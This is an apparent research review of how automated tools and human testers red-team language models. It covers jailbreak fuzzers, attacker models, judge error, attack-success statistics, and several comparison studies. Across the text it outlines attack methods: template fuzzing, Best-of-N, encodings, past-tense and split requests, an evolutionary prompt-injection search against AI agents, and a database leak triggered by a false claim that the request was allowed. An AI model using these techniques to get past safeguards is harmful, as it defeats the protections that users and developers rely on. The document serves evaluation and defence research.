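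Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that heavy safety tuning can protect a model against stronger attackers for longer, so an attack's success doesn't depend only on the gap in ability between attacker and target. Attackers' scores on subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted success better than their scores on science and mathematics, perhaps because many of these attacks work by persuasion.

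The study also forecasts that human testers will become less effective as models improve. This forecast is weaker because it represents a human as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, whereas people can learn new methods and use models to help them. When an automated tool gets a weak result against a new target, its attacker model may just be out of date, so a report should name the attacker model as well as the tool.

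### What tools find

Tools are good at finding variants of known attacks. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a template that had worked on one version of GPT-3.5 failed after an update, but it worked on both versions once they added new text at the beginning. A scanner that stored only the original template would have reported the problem as fixed.

Small changes can still expose failures in recent models. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) started with 97 unsafe requests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused more than 95 percent of them. The team then used seven kinds of change to produce 1,836 altered prompts and sent these to both models. Automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had gone from refusing to complying, but people confirmed only 19 of them.

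Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group, but it listed slurs against another when the researchers simply changed the group and reworded the request. It did so again in all four repeat runs.

Software is also useful for testing encodings, which is tedious to do by hand. Dreadnode's agent tried Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. These attacks succeeded 75 percent of the time, less often than those with no transform, so encoding seems to have given little advantage against Llama Scout.

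Tools can also catch regressions, which are failures that appear or return when developers change a system. A team runs the same attacks on every version and compares the results. This works best with a stored set of attacks, because a fuzzer or attacker model may try different prompts each time, so the scores could change even if the target has not.

### What tools miss

A fuzzer's success depends heavily on its seeds, the templates it starts from. In 2023, Yu and colleagues tested a fuzzer on 46 questions that none of their templates could get Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer. Starting from the five templates that had worked best on other questions, the fuzzer got answers to all 46, using an average of about 22 queries per question. Starting only from templates that had never worked, it got answers to 21, using an average of 359 queries.

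A larger query budget made up for most of this. With 50,000 queries spread over 100 questions, the five best templates from each run together succeeded on 96 percent of the questions when the seeds were good and 93 percent when they were bad. Old seeds are a more serious problem for a scanner, because it doesn't alter them. Of the 77 human-written templates, 47 failed on every question with Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only three did with ChatGPT. A scan with the same list could make Llama-2 look safe because most of the templates were out of date.

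Extra queries help less with producing original attacks. Yu and colleagues admit that their mutated templates often share phrases and structures with the seeds, which makes new kinds of attack hard to discover. Their fuzzer also leaves the test question unchanged, so a simple keyword filter might block it.

*PAPILLON* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuzzer that can work without human-written templates. According to Promptfoo's *Automated LLM Fuzz Jailbreak*, it starts with an empty pool of templates and uses a language model to develop prompts through role-play, added context and expansion. Human ideas still influence the prompts, because people chose those three methods.

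Some successful attack strategies came from people rather than automated search. Panfilov and colleagues list multi-turn attacks, asking about a forbidden subject in the past tense, and splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces. Once discovered, these strategies worked on many models. Tools can then use them too, as happened with Crescendo.

The starting prompts also limit which subjects a tool covers. Moshood and colleagues found 56 safety claims in the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI had published for their two models. Testers could check 29 of these by sending prompts, but SORRY-Bench, the public test set the researchers used, had suitable prompts for only 17 of the 29. A fuzzer that started from the same set could produce thousands of variants without testing the other 12.

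Repetition is a problem even when the starting material is good. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work. OpenAI's remedy is to reward variety during training. One model first suggests many different goals, such as getting advice on how to steal a car. A second model learns to attack the target, earning credit when moderation models flag the reply, when the reply meets the goal, and when the attack differs from earlier attempts.

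Without credit for difference, the attacker could keep using one trick that works, but if only difference counted, it could collect rewards for strange prompts that achieve nothing. OpenAI says the method produces attacks that are both more varied and effective, but its announcement gives no figures. The reward measures difference from the attacker's own past attempts, so an attack can count as new even if human testers have known about it for years.

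A tool can also miss a harm that its judge wasn't designed to detect. LLM-Fuzzer's judge was trained to recognise replies that comply with a harmful request. If a template caused the target to refuse the request but reveal a customer's address, the judge would probably score the reply as 0, and the fuzzer would discard the template. Dreadnode's agent has scorers for many more kinds of failure, including leaks of personal data, but somebody had to think of each one in advance. Its platform lets people correct the automated verdicts, which helps with replies listed as findings. Replies that score too low to be listed are easier to overlook, so a team should also have somebody read a sample of those.

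## How is a successful attack counted and checked?

Researchers calculate the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed, either per attempt or per scenario. An attempt is one prompt or conversation sent to the target. A scenario is one combination of a target and a forbidden outcome, such as getting a particular chatbot to write a phishing email, and testers may make many attempts at it. ASR per attempt is the share of attempts that worked, while ASR per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

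The same results can give very different attack success rates (ASRs) per attempt and per scenario. When Moshood and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, they sent about 3,400 reworded versions of requests that the models had refused. People confirmed 19 successes, so the ASR per attempt was about 0.6 percent. Those successes came from 11 of 167 scenarios, so the ASR per scenario was 6.6 percent. The lower rate measures how often a reworded request got through, and the higher one measures how many scenarios had a weakness this method could find.

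### One attempt or many

Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 2 percent, eight attempts have about a 15 percent chance of at least one success, and 470 attempts have over a 99.9 percent chance. A target that resists 98 percent of attempts is therefore poorly protected against someone who can send several hundred.

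Published comparisons sometimes mix success rates from one try per request with success rates from many. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for GCG, the gradient-based attack, on Llama 2 13B. Huang's method leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The study collected 392 replies to each request with this method, and a scoring program chose the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, it collected one reply per request. If a request has a 1 percent chance of success on each try, it has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

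Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft reran the experiment to test how much the settings mattered. At most settings, about 20 percent of single replies were successes. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with the temperature, the setting that makes replies more random. Higher temperatures reduced the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and a slight chance is often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

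They also repeatedly sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, and 83 percent succeeded within 50 tries each. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88 percent on this model with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60 percent. The judges differed, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, anyone who claims a tool is effective after 50 attempts should show that it beats sending the original request 50 times.

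### Why real attempts are not independent

If the first 50 attempts at a scenario fail, the scenario is probably hard, and the next 50 will probably fail too. The table compares two targets with the same average success rate of 2 percent per attempt. On the first, each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success in every scenario. On the second, the chance is 4 percent in half the scenarios, and the rest can't be broken.

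| Attempts per scenario | ASR per scenario, all at 2% | ASR per scenario, half at 4% and half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 8 | 15% | 14% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 470 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

Putting an average success rate into the formula therefore overstates what many attempts will achieve when scenarios differ in difficulty. Calculating each scenario separately avoids this problem but can produce the opposite error. A request with a 0.3 percent chance of success on each attempt will probably fail 100 times in a row, so a tester would record its rate as zero and predict that it will never succeed, even though it has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

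Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured the size of this error with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR per scenario after 1,000. The separate calculations missed the true figure by an average of 12 percentage points. The researchers' own method missed by 1.7 points. It estimates how the chances of success vary across all the requests, then applies this formula:

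ASR after N attempts = 1 − (1 − ASR after n attempts) × (n / N)^α

α comes from the estimated spread of difficulty, and the share of requests still unbroken shrinks faster when α is larger. If 70 percent of requests have broken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that about 88 percent will have broken after 1,000.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks better. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters and capitalization did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts, but was ahead by the fifteenth.

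Some repeated attempts barely differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that sent one encoded prompt a hundred times to a model with its randomness turned off. The attempts differed only through small variations in how the server processed them, so they amounted to little more than one attempt. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts. A result close to 1 means nearly every reply was different.

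People and adaptive tools learn from each reply, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. Later attempts can also become less likely to succeed, for instance if a refusal earlier in the conversation makes the model more cautious. The formula can't represent either effect with a fixed p. The safest way to find out what 50 attempts achieve is to make 50 attempts at each scenario.

### How judges work

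The simplest judge is a program that looks for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot help with that", and counts every reply without one as a success. It needs almost no computing power, but it counts gibberish as a success and can miss a reply that begins with a refusal and then gives the forbidden instructions. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that changing the reply length allowed to the target could change an attack's success rate by up to 30 percent under this kind of judge.

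A classifier, such as the RoBERTa judge in LLM-Fuzzer, learns from replies that people have labelled. It can recognise harmful content without relying on particular phrases, but it may misjudge replies unlike those in its training data. Mazeika and colleagues therefore tested classifiers on three kinds of text that might mislead them: replies that refuse and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. Many of the classifiers used in earlier research did badly.

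A model judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions for scoring replies. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI used GPT-5.4-mini to score each reply on how far it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of a list of expected harmful content it contained. A reply counted as a success only if it passed all three tests.

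Checked against human labels on 600 replies, this judge wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones. It missed 33 percent of the successes in biology but only 11.4 percent in cybersecurity, a difference that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

Human review is the usual standard for testing the other judges, but people disagree too. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, a score that is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Timm's reviewers reached 0.80 on the replies that two of them labelled, while Moshood's reached only 0.557 when they checked apparent failures.

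Reviewers can also define success differently. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Timm and colleagues required specific, actionable guidance. A reply with vague or muddled instructions for making a weapon could count as a success in the first study and a failure in the second.

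Studies disagree about how reliable model judges are. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), GPT-4o's verdicts had an agreement score of 0.983 with the majority view of three human experts, on samples of 50 replies for each type of attack. Schwinn and colleagues tested four other judges and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than a coin flip.

The choice of replies probably explains much of the gap. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only replies that an initial judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. They then balanced the set so that half the replies were harmful. The experts in *DoubtProbe* agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that their sample contained few difficult cases. Schwinn's result means that judges can be unreliable on flagged replies, which are the ones that end up in a red team's report, but not that they get half of all replies wrong.

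### How volume multiplies errors

A judge with a low error rate can still produce a report in which most findings are false. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 attempts and 100 succeed. If the judge catches 90 percent of the successes and wrongly flags 2 percent of the failures, the report will contain 90 real successes and 198 false ones.

| | Flagged as a success | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
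| True successes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Failures | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 reported hits, or 31 percent, are real. The judge rarely misjudges a reply, but there are 99 failed attacks for every successful one, so false hits outnumber true ones. If half the attempts had succeeded, the same judge would have reported 4,500 true hits and 100 false ones, making 98 percent of its hits real. False hits therefore tend to make up a larger share of the reported hits when the target is well defended.

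Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect on the success rate as an equation:

expected ASR = (share of successes caught × true ASR) + (share of failures flagged × (1 − true ASR))

In the example this gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99, or 2.88 percent, nearly three times the true rate of 1 percent. A team that knows its judge's error rates can calculate the true rate from the measured one, but when successes are rare, a small mistake in those error rates can change the result substantially. If the team believed that the judge flagged 2.5 percent of failures instead of 2 percent, it would estimate a true rate of about 0.4 percent.

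Reading the 288 flagged replies is more dependable, and at a minute each it would take less than five hours. The ten missed successes are much harder to find, because a random sample of 500 unflagged replies would probably contain none of them.

Counting by scenario makes false flags more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, 50 harmless replies have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false success. A tool that stops at the first flagged reply could then report a per-scenario ASR of 64 percent against a target that never gave a harmful reply. A judge may repeat the same mistake on similar replies, which would change the figure.

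Schwinn and colleagues found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a prompt and can try up to 10,000 versions. Across their study, people labelled 6,642 replies that the initial judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them harmful. Some attacks use the judge's score to improve the next prompt, so they may become better at fooling the judge instead of the target. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies for each scenario and multiplying the reported attack success rate by the share of flagged replies that turn out to be harmful.

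Timm and colleagues reduced the risk by counting jailbreak prompts instead of single replies. They reported a jailbreak only if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in a subject area, so a few replies wrongly marked as successes could not produce a finding. A working jailbreak could still go unreported if the judge missed too many successes. If the judge missed 23.6 percent of successes uniformly, a jailbreak that actually worked on 80 percent of requests would seem to work on about 62 percent and wouldn't count.

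### Why only 19 of 312 candidates survived

In Moshood and colleagues' study, people checked every automated finding. The researchers tested whether models departed from the behaviour described in their developers' safety documents under fairly ordinary changes of wording. Unlike a fuzzer or attacker model searching for jailbreaks, they didn't use the models' replies to guide those changes.

Three automated judges voted on each reply and flagged 312 apparent failures. Three researchers then checked whether each new prompt kept the harmful intent of the original and whether the model had really complied. They discussed disagreements, then decided by majority.

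The first question removed most of the candidates. In 159 cases the rewording had lost the harmful intent, so answering the prompt did not count as a failure. Another 18 were dropped because they produced no majority. The researchers read the replies to the other 135 prompts, including 47 whose intent was unclear, and judged that 94 replies did not comply. They could not agree on 22 more, which left 19 confirmed failures, or 6.1 percent of the candidates.

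Many of the candidates behind that 6.1 percent failed because of the prompt and not because a judge had misread the reply, so the figure is not a general accuracy rate for automated judges. Tools that alter prompts can remove their harmful intent. In the study's sample of 150 altered prompts, 89 percent had kept that intent, but only 28 percent of the 312 candidates had. The models were more likely to answer prompts that had become harmless, so faulty tests were overrepresented among the apparent successes. A team that checks a random sample of its prompts could easily miss this.

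The confirmed failures were few, but they contradicted six of the nine documented claims that the researchers could test by looking for refusals. The researchers reviewed only flagged replies, so the true number of failures may be higher.

### HarmBench and the limits of a common yardstick

By 2024, researchers had used at least nine different set-ups to evaluate automated attacks, and their comparisons rarely overlapped. Mazeika and colleagues designed HarmBench to replace these set-ups with one procedure. They wrote 510 forbidden behaviours, fixed the maximum length of the target's reply, and used the same judging method throughout. They also reserved 410 behaviours for final tests, so that developers couldn't adjust an attack or defence to suit them. They ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack worked against every model and defence, no defence stopped every attack,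 and larger models were not consistently harder to break.

HarmBench made comparisons much easier, and researchers still use its requests. But its standard procedure takes one reply to each attack prompt, with the model's randomness turned off, so it doesn't show how the same model would hold up if somebody sent the prompt 1,000 times with randomness on.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they describe the same thing and the test measures it accurately. The first condition rules out comparing the success rate for one attempt with the rate for the best of 392 attempts. The second condition can fail even when everyone uses the same requests, settings and judge, because the judge may make different mistakes on different models.

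In one example, attacks succeed on half of all attempts against each of two models, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. The judge misses more successful attacks on one model and wrongly counts more failed attacks as successes on the other. It reports success rates of 46 and 60 percent, so equally vulnerable models seem to differ by 14 points. Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. In one published test, a rule-based judge gave an attack a 24 percent success rate on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64 and 36 percent.

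The requests need checking as well, because a high success rate is weak evidence that a model is unsafe if the requests aren't clearly harmful. One study's list of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the list's ten prompts about political activities and found only one where answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

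These conditions apply to claims about rates. A red team needs only one confirmed example to prove that a failure is possible, provided that someone else can reproduce it.

### What a finding should record

Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their analysis because the logs from earlier work lacked the necessary detail. A team can avoid this by saving the following for every finding:

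| Item | What to save |
|---|---|
| Exact input | Every message in order, any system prompt, files or tool results, and the original request if software altered it |
| Model version | The dated version where the provider gives one, the date of the test, and any filters around the model |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning level, maximum reply length, and which settings the team left at their defaults |
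| Repeats | The number of attempts and successes with this exact input, and how many other attempts the team made at the scenario |
| Judge | The full reply, the definition of success, the name and version of any automated judge, and who reviewed its verdict |

Moshood and colleagues name the dated version of GPT-5.5 they used and state that they left its reasoning level at medium and supplied no system prompt. Timm and colleagues list each model's reasoning level and the weeks in which they ran the tests. They also disclose that their reviewers were red-teaming specialists and not experts in the subjects of the requests, so they could tell whether instructions were specific and consistent, but not necessarily whether they would work.

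The number of repeats also matters when a developer checks whether a fix worked. Moshood and colleagues reran every prompt behind their 312 candidates four more times, and about 80 percent of the new replies still counted as compliant. Other attacks may work much less consistently. If an attack works 20 percent of the time, it will fail all five of five retests about a third of the time, even if the developer has changed nothing. The developer would need 14 failed retests to bring that chance below 5 percent, and can calculate this number only if the original success rate was recorded.

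## Which finds more when people and tools attack the same targets?

Two large studies from 2025 compared people and tools on the same targets and got opposite headline results. In April, Dreadnode reported that users solved 69.5 percent of the challenges they attacked with automation and 47.6 percent of those they attacked by hand. In October, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations reported that people broke all 29 scenarios in their comparison, while an automated search broke 69 percent. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two research teams counted their results.

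### The Crucible study

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of logs from Crucible, a free website where Dreadnode hosts security puzzles. It covered 30 challenges built on language models, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral. In a typical challenge, the model holds a secret string and has instructions not to reveal it. The website can check the string automatically, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked.

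Users could type into a chat window or send prompts from a script, and Dreadnode supplied sample code for scripting. The 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts, about 2 percent of which succeeded. One user made 37,698 attempts, and 41.1 percent of users never solved anything.

The headline rates are the share of user-challenge pairs that were solved. A pair covers all of one person's attempts at one challenge, and it counts as solved if any attempt succeeded.

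Users did not report how they worked, so the researchers had to infer it from the logs. They divided each user's attempts at a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. In the obvious cases, they used simple rules, counting a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. They also labelled 159 sessions themselves, then trained a classifier, which relied most on the number of requests, followed by the variety of internet addresses and the regularity of the timing.

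Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o checked the sessions that the classifier had marked as likely to be automated, and a session counted as automated if either model flagged it. The published totals don't quite fit this rule, because GPT-4o alone flagged 881 sessions and the final count was 868. Mulla and colleagues accept that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated. This could make automation look more effective than it was if the mislabelled users were people who typed steadily for hours.

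If a user had both manual and automated sessions on a challenge, the pair counted as automated in the headline figure.

| Approach | User-challenge pairs | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | About 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both | 187 | 63.1% |
| Any automation (the two rows above together) | 347 | 69.5% |

The study reports that 5.2 percent of users employed automation, but 347 is 5.2 percent of the pairs. It doesn't report exactly how many users those 347 pairs came from.

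### Did automation cause the difference?

Users chose their own methods, so the gap of nearly 22 points could reflect the people as much as the methods. Someone who writes a script probably plans to keep trying, and may know more about language models than the average visitor. The manual failures also include people who typed three prompts out of curiosity and left.

The two groups also made very different numbers of attempts. Mulla and colleagues give averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session, but these seem to be averages per pair. 347 automated pairs at 472.5 and 6,280 manual pairs at 8.0 come to about 214,200 attempts, which fits the total in the data. If the averages were per session, the 868 automated sessions alone would contain about 410,000 attempts, almost twice that total. On the per-pair reading, the automated pairs made roughly three quarters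 of all attempts and needed about 680 for each challenge solved, against about 17 for the manual pairs.

Extra attempts can greatly raise a success rate even if the prompts don't improve, as the formula for repeated attempts shows. The number of requests also helped define the groups, because any session with ten or fewer requests was classified as manual. A short, unsuccessful session was therefore almost certain to lower the manual success rate.

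Automation is meant for making hundreds of attempts, so the study's result is a fair argument for a team having a script. But it doesn't show that automated prompts are better, or rule out the possibility that the people who wrote scripts were better attackers to begin with.

Neither challenge difficulty nor how mixed pairs were counted explains the higher success rate of automated pairs. If the manual pairs had been spread over the 30 challenges in the same proportions as the automated pairs, their success rate would still have been about 48 percent. Automated pairs had the higher rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although many of those rates are based on only a few people. Counting the mixed pairs as manual instead of automated would raise the manual rate only to 48.1 percent and put the automated rate at 76.9 percent.

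Selection may also have made automation look less effective. As Mulla and colleagues point out, a user who can solve a challenge by hand in five minutes has no reason to write a script. In some of the mixed pairs, the user may have turned to automation after manual prompts failed, which would help explain these pairs' lower success rate.

The study's authors all worked at Dreadnode, which sells automated red-teaming. A better test than the published one would compare each user's results on the challenges they automated with their results on the ones they didn't, and Dreadnode's logs should make this possible. This would control for most differences between users, but not for their reasons for automating a particular challenge.

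### Solving times and two example attacks

Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 for automated ones. The study describes this as a 5.2-fold advantage, but the ratio of those medians is 7.7. Neither figure is strong evidence of which method would be faster on a given challenge, because users solved the easy ones by hand before anyone needed a script. The times were also measured from a user's first submission, so they exclude any time spent writing the script beforehand.

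Mulla and colleagues describe one automated attack and one manual attack. The automated attack targeted a chatbot that could search a database containing a table it was supposed to keep private. A script failed 613 times with variations on database commands and ordinary requests. On the 614th attempt, a small misspelling and a claim that the request was allowed made the model print the private table in the same reply as its refusal. In the manual attack, a user got a secret string from a model in 12 attempts by turning the request into a guessing game with the string as the answer.

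The researchers argue that a person would have abandoned the database attack after a few dozen failures. That is plausible, but the results for this challenge can't confirm it, because only about four people attempted it entirely by hand. According to the results table, none of them succeeded, although the paper's text gives a manual solving time of 167 minutes.

The study also claims, on thin evidence, that automation suits systematic exploration and that people do better where a challenge needs creative reasoning. In a second challenge that also put a chatbot in front of a database, manual pairs succeeded 41 percent of the time and automated pairs 25 percent, but the 25 percent is probably one success in four pairs.

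### The search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) were mainly testing defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used several kinds of adaptive attack on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. On some defences, they used both people and an automated search.

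Those tests used AgentDojo, an environment in which an AI agent carries out tasks such as reading email or arranging travel. The environment checks whether a prompt injection has made the agent do what the attacker wanted, such as sending a message to a particular address.

The search attack is an evolutionary one, like the fuzzers described earlier, but it learns more from each failure:

1. A controller stores past attacks in several separate populations. It sorts them into a grid by length and by how much they differ from one another, and each cell of the grid keeps only its best attack. This preserves variety, because a successful short attack can't push out every long one.
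2. The controller picks some of the best attacks and some at random. It gives them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, together with their scores and the target's responses.
3. Gemini writes eight new attacks.
4. The program tries each one on the target, and another model scores it from 1 to 10 for how close it came to succeeding.
5. The new attacks join the store, and the loop repeats until one succeeds or the program has used 800 queries.

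In this search, an attack that nearly works can guide the next one, whereas LLM-Fuzzer would score it 0 and discard it. The search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues suspect that running several searches in parallel would help more than extending one. When they skimmed the attacks, they noticed only strategies that were already in the literature or on the internet.

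### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They typed attacks into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded. Each successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. The scoring gave people a reason to avoid long attacks that might have worked sooner, while the search had no penalty for length.

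People, unlike the search, also had to let the agent finish the user's own task, although the researchers ignored this requirement when they counted successes for the main paper. The two sides also received different information. Participants saw a false name for each model and didn't know that a defence might be in place. In its tests against filters, the search received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt.

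Most individual submissions failed. Only 0.2 percent worked against GPT-5 Mini at its medium reasoning level when a defence repeated the user's request after any untrusted text. Some success rates are poor measures of the defences. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 percent of submissions worked without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8 percent worked with it. A filter should not make attacks easier, so the rise probably reflects who submitted and how much practice they'd had.

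### What happened on the 29 scenarios

The competition and the search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and usually a defence. Nasr and colleagues first pooled the participants, counting a scenario as broken if any of them succeeded. By that measure, people broke all 29 scenarios, while the search broke 20 (69 percent).

A crowd has a large advantage under this rule because it makes many attempts. The researchers say that usually fewer than 500 people tried each scenario, while the search ran only once on each, with no restarts. They also found that results varied a lot from run to run. If one run had a 30 percent chance of breaking a scenario, ten independent runs would have a 97 percent chance of breaking it at least once.

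The claim that people needed fewer queries has a similar weakness. The researchers report that the best participant used as few as 50, while the automated search was allowed 800. The figure of 50 seems to count only the successful participant's queries. If 400 people had each sent 50, together they would have sent 20,000.

The comparison with individuals is closer. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75 percent, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. Since 75 percent is about 22 scenarios, the best person was ahead of the search by about two. With so few scenarios, another run of the search could easily have closed that gap. The researchers also picked the best person after seeing the results, and people spent different amounts of effort on different scenarios.

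The 69 percent also depends on the targets. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in every one of a larger set of AgentDojo scenarios with no added defence, using a median of 13 queries. Against GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded in 75 percent of them, with a median of 58 queries per success.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that automated methods can't yet replace human red-teaming. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that one run of this search missed nine scenarios that somebody in a large crowd could break. Two coauthors ran the human red-teaming and belong to HackAPrompt, which is known for its prompt-hacking competition. Others, including several at Google DeepMind, worked on the search, so the coauthors had less of a shared interest in the result than Dreadnode's authors did.

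### Why the studies seem to disagree

Dreadnode calculated how often a typical user succeeded with each approach, while *The Attacker Moves Second* mainly reports how many scenarios a whole crowd could break. These results fail Chouldechova and colleagues' first condition for comparing success rates, which is that the rates describe the same thing. Both sets of results can be counted either for a typical user or for the whole crowd.

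| How to count | Crucible | *The Attacker Moves Second* |
|---|---|---|
| One person or one run at a time | Manual 47.6%, automated 69.5% of pairs | Best person 75%, search 69%, two other people below 69% |
| Success by anybody | Manual 28 of 30 challenges, automated 29 of 30 | People 29 of 29, search 20 of 29 |

The large gap in the Crucible data nearly disappears if a challenge counts as solved when any user solves it. Users working only by hand solved 28 of the 30 challenges, and those who used automation solved 29. The manual side had about 18 times as many pairs, so this doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, but it does show how much a crowd can make up for a low individual success rate. In the October study, humans lose most of their lead when they are counted individually.

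The word "automated" also means different things in the two studies. On Crucible, a person wrote or adapted each script and could watch the results and change the approach at any time. More than half of the automated pairs also included manual sessions. The study therefore compares people who used software with people who mostly didn't. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the search ran without a person steering it. It's quite possible that a person with a script does better than a person without one, and that a crowd still does better than a script running on its own.

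The targets also differ. Most Crucible challenges ran on models that were already old in 2025, while the October study used much newer models with added defences.

### Later comparisons

In June 2025, Dreadnode published a follow-up, *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues), that removed the problem of users choosing their own methods. The researchers gave AI agents 70 Crucible challenges, with the same instructions and starter code that people receive. Each model generally had ten runs at a challenge, with up to 100 steps per run. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 at least once, but only 46.9 percent of its runs succeeded.

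The most prominent comparison with people in *AIRTBench* is of speed. The agents finished in minutes what typically took people hours or days. If Dreadnode measured human times as it had in the earlier study, from the first submission to the solution, those times included breaks and nights. Speed is useful to a red team, but it doesn't show that the agents could solve more than people.

The most informative newer test appears in *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, September 2026), which evaluates a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before an AI agent reads it, on the theory that models are less likely to follow instructions in pictures. Seven experts, hired through a specialist company, spent a total of 144 hours attacking a simulated banking agent in AgentDojo, at a cost of about $20,000. They could see the agent's replies and actions. They submitted 2,894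 attacks, of which 386 worked against at least one model.

Two automated attackers also worked on banking tasks. One used reinforcement learning to write a short ending for a fixed attack. The other, an attack agent, ran three searches in parallel, each with a different strategy, and revised whole attacks after seeing how the target responded.

Zhang and colleagues then took every attack that any method had found and replayed it against every model. The table shows how many of 42 combinations of user task and attacker's goal were broken. They say their pooled results use 45 combinations, but the percentages for these four models only fit 42.

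| Model | Text: people alone | Text: people and tools | Image: people alone | Image: people and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 35 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 41 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

When GPT-5.4 mini read ordinary text, the tools broke 15 combinations that seven experts had missed. This is good evidence that tools are still worth using alongside skilled people. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the tools had almost nothing left to find, partly because the researchers had told the model to act without asking for clarification. None of the attacks in their trials had worked when the model had its normal instructions.

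The tools added nothing on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the researchers used them only to replay attacks developed against other models, while the experts could attack both models directly. The result shows only that the replayed attacks didn't transfer well enough to add anything, not what the tools could have done with the same access as the experts.

The pooled figures also can't show whether people or tools found more. They count a combination only once even if both could break it, and the paper gives no matching total for the tools alone. The experts might have found several weaknesses in GPT-5.4 mini that the tools missed, or none.

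Some apparent comparisons include no human test. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) compares an automated method for attacking AI agents with manual red-teaming, random fuzzing and static analysis. According to the paper, the figures for the other three represent typical outcomes from the security literature, and the researchers didn't run those experiments themselves. Those figures can't support a claim that the automated method beat people.

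### An experiment that would settle more

A better experiment would assign methods to testers instead of letting them choose. Before it began, every tester would attack a separate set of hard targets, to provide a measure of skill. The main test could then use four conditions:

| Condition | Attempts per scenario | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tester types every prompt | 50 | The effect of skill, by comparing stronger and weaker testers |
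| Tester uses an attack tool | 50 | The effect of the tool when attempts are equal |
| Tester uses an attack tool | 800 | The effect of having more attempts |
| Tool runs unattended | 800 | What the tester adds to the tool |

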